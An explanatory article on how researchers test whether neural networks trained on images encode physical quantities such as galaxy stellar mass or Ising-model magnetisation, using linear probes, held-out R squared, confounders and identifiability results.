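# What neural networks trained on images encode about the physical world, and how this is tested

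## What does it mean for a network trained on images to encode physics?

An image network is a computer program that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels of a picture into an output, such as the name of the object shown. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, picture after picture, until the outputs score well. Often this procedure includes no explicit information about mass, distance or speed. Yet researchers can recover physical quantities from the trained network's inner workings, such as the mass of the stars in a galaxy, the depth of a scene in a photograph, or the direction in which a ball is moving. They then say that the network "encodes" the quantity, or even that it has learned some physics. Those phrases cover at least four different claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

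Astronomers have a practical reason to tell the claims apart. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, point out that astronomers want to use these networks to discover astrophysics as well as make predictions, and for discovery it matters how the network reaches its answer. How it does so matters for measurement too. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) argues that the case against using such a network in cosmology rests on accountability, not accuracy. The network, AION-1, takes in both the image and a map of the objects that the survey's software detected, and that map can override the pixels and bias the estimated distances.

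The other, more general reason is that test scores don't fully show what a model has learned, so people would like to judge this from its internals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table. It would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game. When a network is in real use, people worry about whether it will also perform well on inputs unlike the test set, which depends on how it gets its answers.

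### From pixels to activations

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a common design for image networks. Given a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, the network cuts it into 14 rows of 14 square patches, 196 in all, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch is a list of 768 values, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The network multiplies that list by a table of weights to get a new list, which also has 768 numbers in the paper's smallest version, and adds numbers that mark the patch's position in the picture. It also includes one extra list that belongs to no patch and will come to represent the whole picture.

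These 197 lists then pass through 12 stages of computation, called layers, one after another. In this design, each layer has two steps. First, in a step called attention, each list takes in a weighted mixture of the others, so that what is in one corner of the picture can affect the numbers for another. Then a small network transforms each list separately. Both steps add their result to the list instead of replacing it, so information from earlier layers can survive into later ones.

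An activation is a number that a unit in the network produces for a given input. Activations change with the picture, while the weights stay fixed. A layer's activations form a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can also be treated as a point in space. To get one manageable vector per picture, researchers often average the activations over the picture's patches. Zhang and colleagues do this for AION-1, so at each layer a galaxy becomes a point in a space with 768 axes, and galaxies with similar activations lie close together. Nobody has assigned meanings to the axes, so researchers have to test whether any direction in this space corresponds to greater mass.

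Almost all work on this question uses a frozen network, meaning researchers study its activations after training without changing its weights.

### What the network is scored on

The training target is whatever the network's output has to match during training. Three kinds of target cover most image networks.

Classification is the oldest of these training tasks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained some of their networks on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. The network outputs a score for each class, and training raises the score of the correct class.

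In reconstruction, the network predicts a part of the image that was hidden from it. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, cut 3 million galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope into small patches, hid 90% of the patches, and trained a network to fill them in. They hid more than the usual 75% because even tiny networks did well at that level, which suggests that galaxy images are so repetitive that a network can do well by interpolating between neighbouring patches.

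The last kind of target comes from comparing views. Cheng, Fouesneau and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for JWST Galaxy Images and Low Resolution Spectra*, took 1.4 million images from the James Webb Space Telescope and made ten altered views of each (two large crops and eight small ones), using random flips, rotations and added noise. One copy of the network, the student, is trained to match the output that another copy, the teacher, gives for a different view of the same galaxy. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, which helps stop both copies from settling on one constant output for everything. The training also includes a hidden-patch task. The choice of alterations matters because it determines what the network is trained to ignore. Rotation is included because a galaxy's orientation on the sky depends on where the Earth happens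 to be.

Filling in patches and comparing views are both forms of self-supervised training: the target comes from the images themselves, and no human labels enter.

### Variables, relationships, and what counts as "not trained on it"

A physical variable is a quantity of the depicted system that someone can measure or compute without the network. One example is stellar mass, the total mass of a galaxy's stars. Astronomers infer it by fitting models of star populations to the galaxy's light rather than measuring it directly, so a network's "error" is partly disagreement with another model. A physical relationship connects variables. For example, more massive galaxies are brighter because they have more stars. A network could encode the variables without the relationship, just as a spreadsheet can have columns for mass and brightness but no formula linking them.

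A galaxy's stellar mass is related to its brightness and colour, which makes it less surprising to find mass encoded in a network trained on images. *A Demonstration of a Neural Network as a Bridge Between Galaxy Simulations and Surveys* (2026) describes a very small network, with a single layer between input and output, that estimates the stellar masses of real galaxies from only their brightness and colour in a few broad bands. Any image network that keeps track of brightness and colour therefore already has most of the information needed to estimate stellar mass.

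People who say that a network was never trained on mass may mean it loosely or strictly. In the loose sense, mass was not the label, but the labels may correlate with it. Wu and Walmsley also study Zoobot, a network trained on the shapes that volunteers assigned to about a million galaxies. Those shape labels carry some information about mass because smooth elliptical galaxies include many of the most massive ones. In the strict sense, the network had no labels for mass or for anything that could stand in for it, which is true of self-supervised networks. *Self-supervised Synthetic Pretraining for Inference of Stellar Mass Embedded in Dense Gas* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a network pretrained on pictures of fractals yielded markedly better predictions of the masses of stars forming in gas than the same kind of network with random weights.

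Even the strict sense has a loophole when the images themselves are the training target. A galaxy's apparent brightness is roughly the sum of its pixel values, so a network trained to reproduce those pixels is in effect trained on brightness, even without a brightness label. To close this loophole, Li and colleagues call a quantity "emergent" only if no simple function could compute it from the network's output, and "learned" only if no comparably simple function could compute it from the raw input. Apparent brightness fails both conditions. Stellar mass is more likely to meet them, but this shouldn't be assumed, because brightness and colour already go a long way towards predicting it.

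### Correlation, R squared and confounders

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Suppose a unit has activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for five galaxies, and the base-10 logarithms of their stellar masses, measured in solar masses, are 9, 9.5, 10.5, 10 and 11. Then r is 0.9 rather than 1 because the third and fourth masses are out of order.

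R squared (R²) scores predictions by comparing their errors with the errors from always guessing the average. It is 1 minus the sum of the predictions' squared errors divided by the sum of the squared errors from guessing the average. Suppose three galaxies have masses 9, 10 and 11, and the predictions are 9.5, 10 and 10.5. The squared errors sum to 0.5, while guessing 10 every time would give 2, so R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and predictions worse than that score below 0.

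The score means little unless it comes from held-out data, which are examples not used to fit the predictor. A formula with 768 adjustable coefficients can typically match the masses of 768 galaxies exactly, even if those masses have been shuffled at random. Cheng and colleagues had several images of some galaxies, so they kept all images of each galaxy on the same side of the split to avoid using the same galaxy for both fitting and testing.

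A held-out R² also needs a baseline for comparison. Cheng and colleagues predicted stellar mass with an R² of 0.780 for galaxies at redshifts between 1 and 3, using their image network's activations and two numbers for the overall flux. (Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light by cosmic expansion, which astronomers use as a measure of distance.) Using only the galaxy's brightness in a single filter gives an R² of 0.750, with a slightly smaller typical error. Predicting redshift from the image activations gave an R² of only 0.139.

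A confounder is a third quantity that influences both a feature (a unit or direction in the activations treated as representing one thing) and a physical variable, making them correlate. Distance does this in galaxy surveys. Faraway galaxies look faint, so a survey detects them only if they are intrinsically bright, which usually means massive. A feature that responds to how far away a galaxy looks, and not to its mass, can therefore still correlate with mass. In a made-up example, four nearby galaxies have feature values 1, 1, 2, 2 and masses 9, 10, 9, 10, while four distant ones have feature values 3, 3, 4, 4 and masses 10, 11, 10, 11. The correlation is zero within each group but 0.63 across all eight galaxies, so someone who didn't separate the two groups could easily conclude that the feature encodes mass.

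### Four claims about one network

In *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a network called AstroPT to reconstruct patches of 8.7 million galaxy images. Some versions predict each patch from the ones before it. Others fill in hidden patches, and the discussion here is about those. The training data did not include masses, so what could it mean to say that such a network encodes stellar mass?

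The weakest claim is that mass can be decoded from the network. A probe, which is a small model fitted to the frozen network's activations, can predict the masses of galaxies it was not fitted on. For the smallest patch-filling version, with about a million weights, the held-out R² is 0.446. To test how much of this information goes beyond brightness, Duraphe and colleagues calculated how much heavier or lighter each galaxy is than its luminosity (its intrinsic brightness) would suggest, and probed for that difference alone. R² fell to 0.085, and it stayed between 0.07 and 0.11 in every version they tried. They state that a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information.

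A stronger claim is that mass is prominent, meaning that it shows up in the main directions of the activations when these are found without labels. The usual method ranks directions by how widely the galaxies spread along them. If mass were prominent, the galaxies would line up roughly from light to heavy along one of the first few directions. A probe can succeed even if mass isn't prominent, because it can use a direction along which the activations hardly vary. In Wu and Walmsley's patch-filling network, the leading features respond mostly to saturated stars, ghost reflections and other imaging faults, which are large and varied and which the network has to redraw like everything else. Mass comes closer to being prominent in *Minuet* (2025), a network that compresses each galaxy image into five numbers. It correlates most with the fifth number.

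The next claim is that the information about mass inside the network affects its output. Testing this requires changing that information and checking whether the output changes in the expected way. For a patch-filling network, one would alter the activations to correspond to a heavier galaxy and check whether the filled-in patches look like parts of one. Duraphe and colleagues did part of this test. They copied activations between galaxies of similar luminosity but different leftover mass, and the probe's estimate moved towards the value for the galaxy that the activations came from. Because this result concerns the probe's estimate rather than the network's reconstruction, it leaves open whether the network itself uses the information about mass.

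Use is stronger than decodability in what it asserts, but the two can come apart in either direction. In AION-1, Zhang and colleagues found one component from which a galaxy's spatial extent was easiest to decode, and disabling it made almost no difference to the network's redshift predictions. A different component mattered a great deal for dusty galaxies, although probes of its output recovered only weak information about dust. (Nor is being used the same as being steerable, where pushing along a direction changes one quantity in the output and leaves the rest intact; Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, tests decodability, prominence and steerability separately on simulated fluid flow.)

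The strongest claim is that the network has learned the right law, meaning that it relates mass to other quantities as nature does. Raising the mass encoded in the network should then brighten the filled-in patches by the amount that the mass–brightness relationship gives, for unusual galaxies as well as typical ones. Duraphe and colleagues report a result consistent with this. Each linear probe defines a direction in activation space along which its prediction rises fastest, and in the smallest patch-filling version the directions for mass and luminosity are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.97 (1 is parallel, 0 is perpendicular). But the directions for mass and redshift also have a cosine of 0.50, which Duraphe and colleagues attribute mainly to the survey missing faint distant galaxies. The geometry reproduces the correlations in the catalogue, whether they come from the physics of stars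 or from the limits of a telescope.

To tell whether a network has encoded a real physical law, one has to test it on a new task that depends on that law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a network trained on sequences of planetary positions instead of images. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces, and the forces it then predicted implied a law of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's.

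## Why would learning from images capture physical quantities?

AstroPT was trained without stellar masses, yet a probe recovered some information about mass from its activations. The usual explanation starts with the small number of causes behind an image. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, but a much smaller set of facts accounts for most of them: which objects are present, how big and far away they are, and where the light comes from. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard picture as two steps. First, values are drawn at random for a few hidden causes, called latent variables. Those values then produce the image.

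Suppose a network is trained to fill in the missing half of a picture of a ball. The missing pixels depend largely on the ball's radius, its position and the direction of the light. There are far too many possible pictures to memorise, but a network that computes something equivalent to the radius, position and light direction can fill in balls it has never seen. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions, so it tends to produce weights that track these variables.

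A network can learn a physical quantity from images only if that quantity affects the pixels. It can't learn the weight of a sealed box from photographs if the box looks the same full or empty. The training target also has to depend on the quantity. A network trained to sort pictures into day and night, for example, does not need to encode the radius of a ball.

Even when both conditions hold, a network may learn an easier cue in place of the physical quantity. If every large ball in the training pictures is red, the network can use colour instead of size. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) summarises work by Hermann and colleagues, who proposed that networks can favour a cue that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports experiments in which a misleading cue became easier to learn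 as its correlation with the true label rose.

Networks also encode quantities that their training task doesn't obviously require. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) trained networks only to name the category of an object in computer-generated pictures. In one set of pictures, linear predictions of the object's size from a trained network's activations had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the raw pixels. In another set, the correlations for horizontal position were 0.99 and 0.92, so linear predictions from the pixels were already accurate. The researchers didn't test the same network with random weights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over pixels came from training and how much from the architecture.

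### A network that computes magnetisation

We can follow the whole argument down to individual weights in the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism. Each site of a square grid holds a spin, s, which is +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins match. At low temperature most spins point the same way, which physicists call the ordered phase. Above a critical temperature of about 2.27, in the model's units, heat breaks up the alignment and the phase is disordered.

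A snapshot of the spins is a small black-and-white picture if +1 is drawn as white and −1 as black. Its magnetisation is the average spin, m = (1/N) Σ sᵢ, where N is the number of sites. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) points out that magnetisation is the brightness of the picture, while energy depends on the number of borders between light and dark sites.

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a network with 100 hidden units (units between input and output) to sort simulated snapshots into the two phases, without giving it the magnetisation. It correctly sorted 94% of new snapshots on a 10 × 10 lattice and up to 99% on a 40 × 40 lattice.

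To explain this, they built a network by hand with only three hidden units. Each unit adds up all the spins with equal weights and compares the result with a threshold ε between 0 and 1. The three units compute

(m − ε)/(1 + ε), (−m − ε)/(1 + ε) and (m + ε)/(1 + ε),

and each outputs 1 if its value is positive and 0 otherwise. Call these outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃. Then h₁ detects snapshots that are mostly up, h₂ detects those that are mostly down, and h₃ is on unless the snapshot is mostly down. The score for "ordered" is 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃, and the score for "disordered" is −2h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃. Here are three snapshots of a 4 × 4 lattice with ε = 0.5. The table leaves out the division by 1 + ε, which doesn't change any signs.

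| Spins | m | m − ε | −m − ε | m + ε | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Ordered score | Disordered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 up, 2 down | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 up, 14 down | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 9 up, 7 down | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

A hand-built network only shows what is possible, so Carrasquilla and Melko also trained a three-unit network from random weights. During training, the weighted sum in each unit became approximately linear in the magnetization m. *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* (2018) reports the same pattern with 100 hidden units.

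In these networks, the hidden units are the only route from the picture to the answer, so the networks use the magnetisation that can be decoded from those units. But a plain average of the input already gives the magnetisation, so it wouldn't count as "learned" by the standard that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set.

### Which quantity did the network settle on?

Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, worked out the formula a trained network had learned. An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other, such as the size of m for a very large lattice. Their network turns each small patch of the lattice into a number, averages those numbers over the whole lattice, and converts the average into a probability. They made the patches progressively smaller and checked when performance dropped.

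When each patch is a single spin s, which is either +1 or −1, s² is always 1, so any function of the patch reduces to f₀ + f₁s for some constants f₀ and f₁. The average over the lattice is then f₀ + f₁m, so the network's output can depend only on m. Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the network's last value before the probability against |m| and found a straight line. The network therefore computes sigmoid(w|m| + b), where w and b are fitted constants and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

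Patches of two neighbouring spins allow one more term, the product of the two, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. When Wetzel and Scherzer trained this version, its last value followed the average product rather than |m|. That average is the energy per spin with the sign reversed. The error on held-out snapshots fell from 0.189 with single spins to about 0.0000001 with pairs; random guessing would score 0.693.

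So a network that could have used the magnetisation, the textbook order parameter, used the energy instead and did better. Magnetisation can fail, for example, on a 4 × 4 snapshot with a white left half and a black right half. This snapshot has m = 0, so the three-unit network classifies it as disordered, even though 20 of its 24 neighbouring pairs match, compared with about 12 for random spins. High accuracy at sorting phases therefore doesn't show which physical quantity a network computes.

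Carrasquilla and Melko found a case where a network used only a simple cue. In a related model, the Ising gauge theory, the spins sit on the links of the grid, and in the lowest-energy states the four spins around every small square multiply to +1. Physicists care about these states because of a global pattern of closed loops. A convolutional network, which scans small filters across the picture, distinguished them from random states with 100% accuracy. Carrasquilla and Melko then made test snapshots in which many of the local products were no longer +1, and others that kept most of them at +1 but disrupted the global pattern. The results indicated that the network relied only on the local products.

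### SciNet and the Sun-centred angles

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, went beyond simple averages of the input with a network called SciNet. In its best-known experiment, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, rather than photographs, and had to predict the same two angles for the following weeks. The angles came from a simulation with circular orbits, which produced 3,665 weekly observations from within Copernicus's lifetime.

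SciNet compresses its input into two activations in a narrow middle layer. For each week, it adds a fixed amount, learned in training, to each activation. A final part turns the activations back into angles seen from Earth. The predictions were off by less than 0.4% of a full circle. Iten and colleagues found that each activation in the middle layer was a linear combination of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although SciNet had never received those angles.

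SciNet finds Sun-centred angles largely because of the rule that each step adds a fixed amount. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. Seen from Earth, Mars speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards, which no fixed weekly step can reproduce. Iten and colleagues say that SciNet uses Sun-centred angles when forced to find variables that change in a very simple way. The researchers didn't supply the answer, but they built in a strong preference for answers of this kind.

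Krenn's commentary on the work, *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, emphasises two other design choices: the narrow middle layer and a requirement that its units carry independent information. Their effect is clearest in another experiment, where SciNet received 50 simulated positions of a damped pendulum and had three middle units. After training, one unit encoded the damping, another encoded the spring constant, and the third barely varied. But the simulation varied damping and spring constant independently. Iten and colleagues leave correlated variables to future work, and in galaxy surveys mass, brightness and colour are all correlated.

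SciNet's middle units held mixtures of the two Sun-centred angles. The fixed-step rule can't exclude such mixtures, because the sum and difference of the angles also grow steadily, by about 10.6 and 3.2 degrees a week respectively.

### Many internal arrangements fit the same images

Locatello and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity is general. Any two or more statistically independent latent variables can be scrambled in infinitely many reversible ways that make every new variable depend on every old one, yet give the new set exactly the same distribution as the old set. A process that unscrambles the new variables and then draws the picture will produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images can reveal which set of variables generated them.

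Suppose, for example, that an object's size a and brightness b are independent, and that each is measured so that it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. An object with a = 1 and b = 0 has u = v ≈ 0.71, and if a rises to 2, both u and v rise to about 1.41. A network with one unit for u and another for v has no single unit for size. But a linear probe that reads both units can recover the size exactly, because a = (u + v)/√2.

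This is why a network can encode physical variables without having a separate unit or axis for each one. Failing to find a "mass unit" is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't encode mass. If the scrambling is nonlinear, the information is still there, but a linear probe may not recover it.

The arrangement can also change between training runs. *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (2024) reports that when a network with two hidden units was trained repeatedly, each unit could settle on either of two opposite ways of labelling the phases. All four combinations were equally likely, and the output layer corrected for the differences.

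Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks to compress and redraw images, using six methods designed to store each variable separately. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the variables. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the networks that had separated the variables well without using labels.

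The theorem rules out success for arbitrary image-generating processes without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, and researchers have since tried to identify which assumptions are enough. For classification, Reizinger and colleagues assume that the latent variables of each class cluster around a centre, that there are many well-spread centres, and that no two settings of the latent variables give the same image. Under these assumptions, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible error must have activations that are a linear function of the latent variables. In their simulations with 100 classes, linear recovery gave an R² of 0.998 with 5 latent variables and 0.821 with 20. With 5 variables but much tighter clusters, it fell to 0.655.

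Zhou and Klindt (2026) show in *Complete or Sparse* that, in their setting, the guarantee covers only the combinations of latent variables that the labels depend on. If the labels depend on size and brightness but not on distance, the network may encode distance in any form or not at all. If a layer has fewer units than there are combinations the labels depend on, the best solution generally distorts the variables nonlinearly.

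Zhou and Klindt also derive conditions under which each unit represents exactly one variable. These include having as many units as variables, activations that are never negative, and a penalty on large activations. A large image network is unlikely to have exactly as many units as there are variables.

Similar results exist for self-supervised training. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied a method that makes the activations for related observations agree while pushing all activations towards a bell-curve distribution. They proved that it recovers the latent variables linearly if those variables also follow a bell curve. They also proved that no other distribution gives this guarantee within the class of worlds they considered, though small departures from a bell curve have only a limited effect. *DSReg* (2026) notes that even then the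 variables are recovered only up to a rotation, which is the mixing of a and b described above. Recovering individual variables therefore requires a further constraint.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes between learning the same representation in every training run and learning one that matches the variables behind the data. Agreement between separately trained networks therefore doesn't show that they have learned physical quantities, because two networks can agree perfectly while both mix mass with distance.

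### How the data affect what gets learned

These proofs describe networks that have reached the best possible solution. A real network reaches it gradually, if at all, and what it learns along the way depends on how much each regularity in the data helps reduce its error. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, measure this with an analogue of magnetic susceptibility, which is the change in magnetisation per small change in an external field. Their analogue is the change in a network's error per small change in a physical parameter h of the data.

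Retraining for every small change would be expensive. Hitchcock and colleagues instead sample many sets of weights close to the current ones, favouring those with low error, and calculate how the average over the sample would respond. In symbols,

χ(h) = (1/nβ) · ∂/∂h E[φ(w)],

where φ(w) is the error of the network with weights w, E is the average over the sampled weights, and nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low error.

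Hitchcock and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems rather than photographs. One is percolation, where each site of a 16 × 16 lattice is occupied or empty and a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The network predicts the lattice one site at a time, and the parameter h controls how densely the lattice is filled. Most sites don't affect whether a path exists, so the researchers isolated the contribution of "critical" sites, which must be occupied, given the earlier sites, for a path to be possible. This contribution was largest for sparse lattices, which suggested that percolation is easier to learn from them. They tested this by retraining. Networks trained more often on sparse lattices learned to generate tall connected clusters sooner, while those trained more often on dense lattices learned later. This is probably because dense lattices often have a path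 by chance, so knowing the rule does little to improve predictions.

The other system is a box of colliding particles under gravity, and the network predicts where they will be a moment later. Hitchcock and colleagues took h to be a weighting towards states with large collision forces. They measured the susceptibility of the attention heads, which pass information between particles. The susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that the heads suited data with fewer collisions. It turned negative at about the time the error on colliding particles fell sharply. The same measurement on the whole network stayed flat.

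## How are physical quantities read out of networks trained on galaxy images?

Researchers need galaxies with catalogued masses or redshifts to fit probes for those quantities. Most probes of galaxy networks are linear, meaning they predict a quantity with a weighted sum of the network's activations.

### Fitting a linear probe

Write the activations as a table X, with a row for each galaxy and a column for each unit, and the catalogue values as a list y. Subtract the average from every column of X and from y. The probe's predictions are then Xw, where w contains one weight per unit. Ridge regression, the usual way to choose the weights, minimises the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

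w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Xᵀy measures how closely each unit follows the quantity. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for units that duplicate each other, and a larger λ gives smaller weights.

Here is a made-up network with two units and four galaxies. Luminosity and mass are on logarithmic scales, measured from their averages.

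| Galaxy | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Luminosity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2.5 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |

XᵀX is 4 times the identity matrix, and Xᵀy for luminosity is (8, 4). With λ = 0 the weights are therefore 2 and 1, which predict all four luminosities exactly. With λ = 1 they shrink to 1.6 and 0.8, and the prediction for galaxy D falls from 3 to 2.4.

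The penalty makes the fit to these four galaxies worse, but it can greatly improve predictions for new galaxies. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) used linear regression to predict the share of votes for tightly wound spiral arms. They had this value for only 3,676 galaxies and kept 735 of them for testing. The held-out R² was 0.411 with 768 activations from a mid-sized AstroPT, but −0.177, worse than guessing the average, with 2,048 activations from the largest AstroPT. The largest network did better than the mid-sized one at predicting mass from the same survey's images, so the likely cause is overfitting, because the regression had to fit 2,048 weights using only about 2,900 galaxies.

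Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready*, ran images of 365,513 galaxies from the Euclid space telescope through DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on about 142 million pictures from the web. Each image gave 384 activations. For each quantity, they fitted the probe on 80% of the galaxies and tested it on the remaining 20%. They chose λ from 13 values between 0.001 and 1,000, using only the training galaxies. Choosing it on the test galaxies would have inflated the score.

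The held-out R² was 0.596 for ellipticity (how elongated the galaxy looks), 0.511 for peak surface brightness, 0.390 for the difference between peak and total brightness, and 0.377 for the size of the aperture around the galaxy. These scores may seem low, since software can measure all four quantities directly from the original image. Part of the reason is probably that Xie and colleagues rescaled the pixel values in every image to run from 0 to 1, which removes its absolute brightness. The probe for peak brightness has to rely on indirect cues, such as how noisy the background looks next to the galaxy.

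### Linear and nonlinear probes

In the made-up network, mass equals luminosity plus half the product of the two units' activations. No weighted sum of the activations can produce that product, so the best linear probe for mass is off by 0.5 for every galaxy. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, could predict all four masses correctly.

A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also learn to compute much of the answer itself. Given enough labelled galaxies, a large enough probe would learn to estimate mass from the raw pixels alone. Linear probes limit this problem and give a single direction in activation space that researchers can compare with others.

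Xie and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on four yes-or-no questions about galaxy shape, using 1% of the available labels. The nonlinear probe, which had one hidden layer of 128 units, scored higher in all 12 paired runs, although it did no better than trivial guessing on the question about spiral arms. The comparison may be unfair to the linear probe, which may not have finished learning. Each question had fewer than 700 training galaxies and the batches held up to 4,096, so 25 passes through the data meant only 25 small updates to the weights.

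### What became decodable in AstroPT, and when

Duraphe and colleagues in the UniverseTBD collaboration trained AstroPT in three sizes, with about 1, 21 and 100 million weights, on each of its two tasks (predicting the next patch and filling in hidden ones). Each version went once through the 8.7 million images from the DESI Legacy Survey. They saved copies of each version during training and fitted ridge probes at every layer of every copy.

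The three chosen quantities were expected to be increasingly hard to extract. Apparent brightness in red light is close to a sum of pixel values. Redshift has to be inferred from colours and other cues. The specific star formation rate, the rate at which a galaxy forms stars divided by its stellar mass, is even more indirect.

The probes succeeded in that order. Brightness became decodable first and reached the highest R². Redshift followed more slowly. Specific star formation remained weak, with a final R² between 0.23 and 0.31. Depth in the network gave a similar pattern, with brightness decodable from the early layers on and redshift weak near the input but stronger later. (Probing layer by layer is a common way to locate where information appears. Zhang and colleagues did it at 14 stages of AION-1.)

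The order was the same for all three sizes and both tasks, which Duraphe and colleagues take as evidence that it comes from the learning problem rather than the training recipe. But both tasks score the network on pixels, so the order might be different for a network trained to compare views. The benefit of size was less consistent than the order. In the versions that predict the next patch, the R² for redshift rose from 0.410 for the smallest to 0.573 for the largest. In those that fill in hidden patches, it rose only from 0.328 to 0.349, and the middle-sized version was slightly worse than the smallest.

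Errors in the catalogue may also explain the weak result on star formation. A probe can't predict random errors in its labels, so if half the variation in the catalogued rates were error, even perfect knowledge of the true rates would give an R² of only 0.5. Such errors wouldn't explain why redshift becomes easier to decode in deeper layers.

### Angles between probe directions

A linear probe's weights give its direction, so the cosine of the angle between two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ is w₁·w₂ / (|w₁||w₂|). A negative value means the probes point in partly opposite directions.

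Duraphe and colleagues found these cosines at the end of training. "Leftover mass" is how much heavier a galaxy is than expected from its luminosity.

| AstroPT version | Luminosity and mass | Specific star formation and mass | Redshift and mass | Luminosity and leftover mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next patch, 1 million | 0.95 | −0.59 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Next patch, 21 million | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
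| Next patch, 100 million | 0.92 | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| Hidden patches, 1 million | 0.97 | −0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Hidden patches, 21 million | 0.95 | −0.63 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Hidden patches, 100 million | 0.95 | −0.59 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The signs match what astronomers know about galaxies. Luminosity rises with mass, and so does the star formation rate, though less than proportionally. If the star formation rate grows as mass to the power 0.8, for example, a galaxy ten times as massive forms stars 6.3 times as fast, and its specific rate is 37% lower. Many of the most massive galaxies have also stopped forming stars.

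Duraphe and colleagues attribute the positive cosine between redshift and mass mainly to the survey missing faint distant galaxies. This effect, called Malmquist bias, grows quickly with distance. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a galaxy ten times as far away has to be a hundred times as luminous for the survey to detect it.

### Would other networks give the same angles?

Duraphe and colleagues conclude that the probe directions recover known physical structure and that the network represents the quantities in a physically coherent way. There is a simpler explanation, which follows from the ridge formula. Let A stand for (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, so that w = Ay. A depends on the activations but not on the labels. Now suppose that one label is a multiple of another plus a remainder, y₂ = a·y₁ + e. Then

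w₂ = Ay₂ = a·Ay₁ + Ae = a·w₁ + Ae.

If the remainder e is noise unrelated to the activations, Ae is zero on average, and the expected w₂ is a·w₁. The two directions are then the same if a is positive and opposite if a is negative. The derivation makes no assumption about what the network has learned, so it applies equally to a network with random weights or to the raw pixels.

In the made-up network, the linear probes for luminosity and mass have a cosine of 1, although the activations contain everything needed to tell the two quantities apart. The leftover mass is half the product of the two units, and Ae is exactly zero, so the two probes are identical.

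Even activations that carried no information would give a similar result. If X were filled with random numbers, both probes would fit noise, but in related ways, because their labels are related. With enough units, the cosine would be close to the correlation between the two labels.

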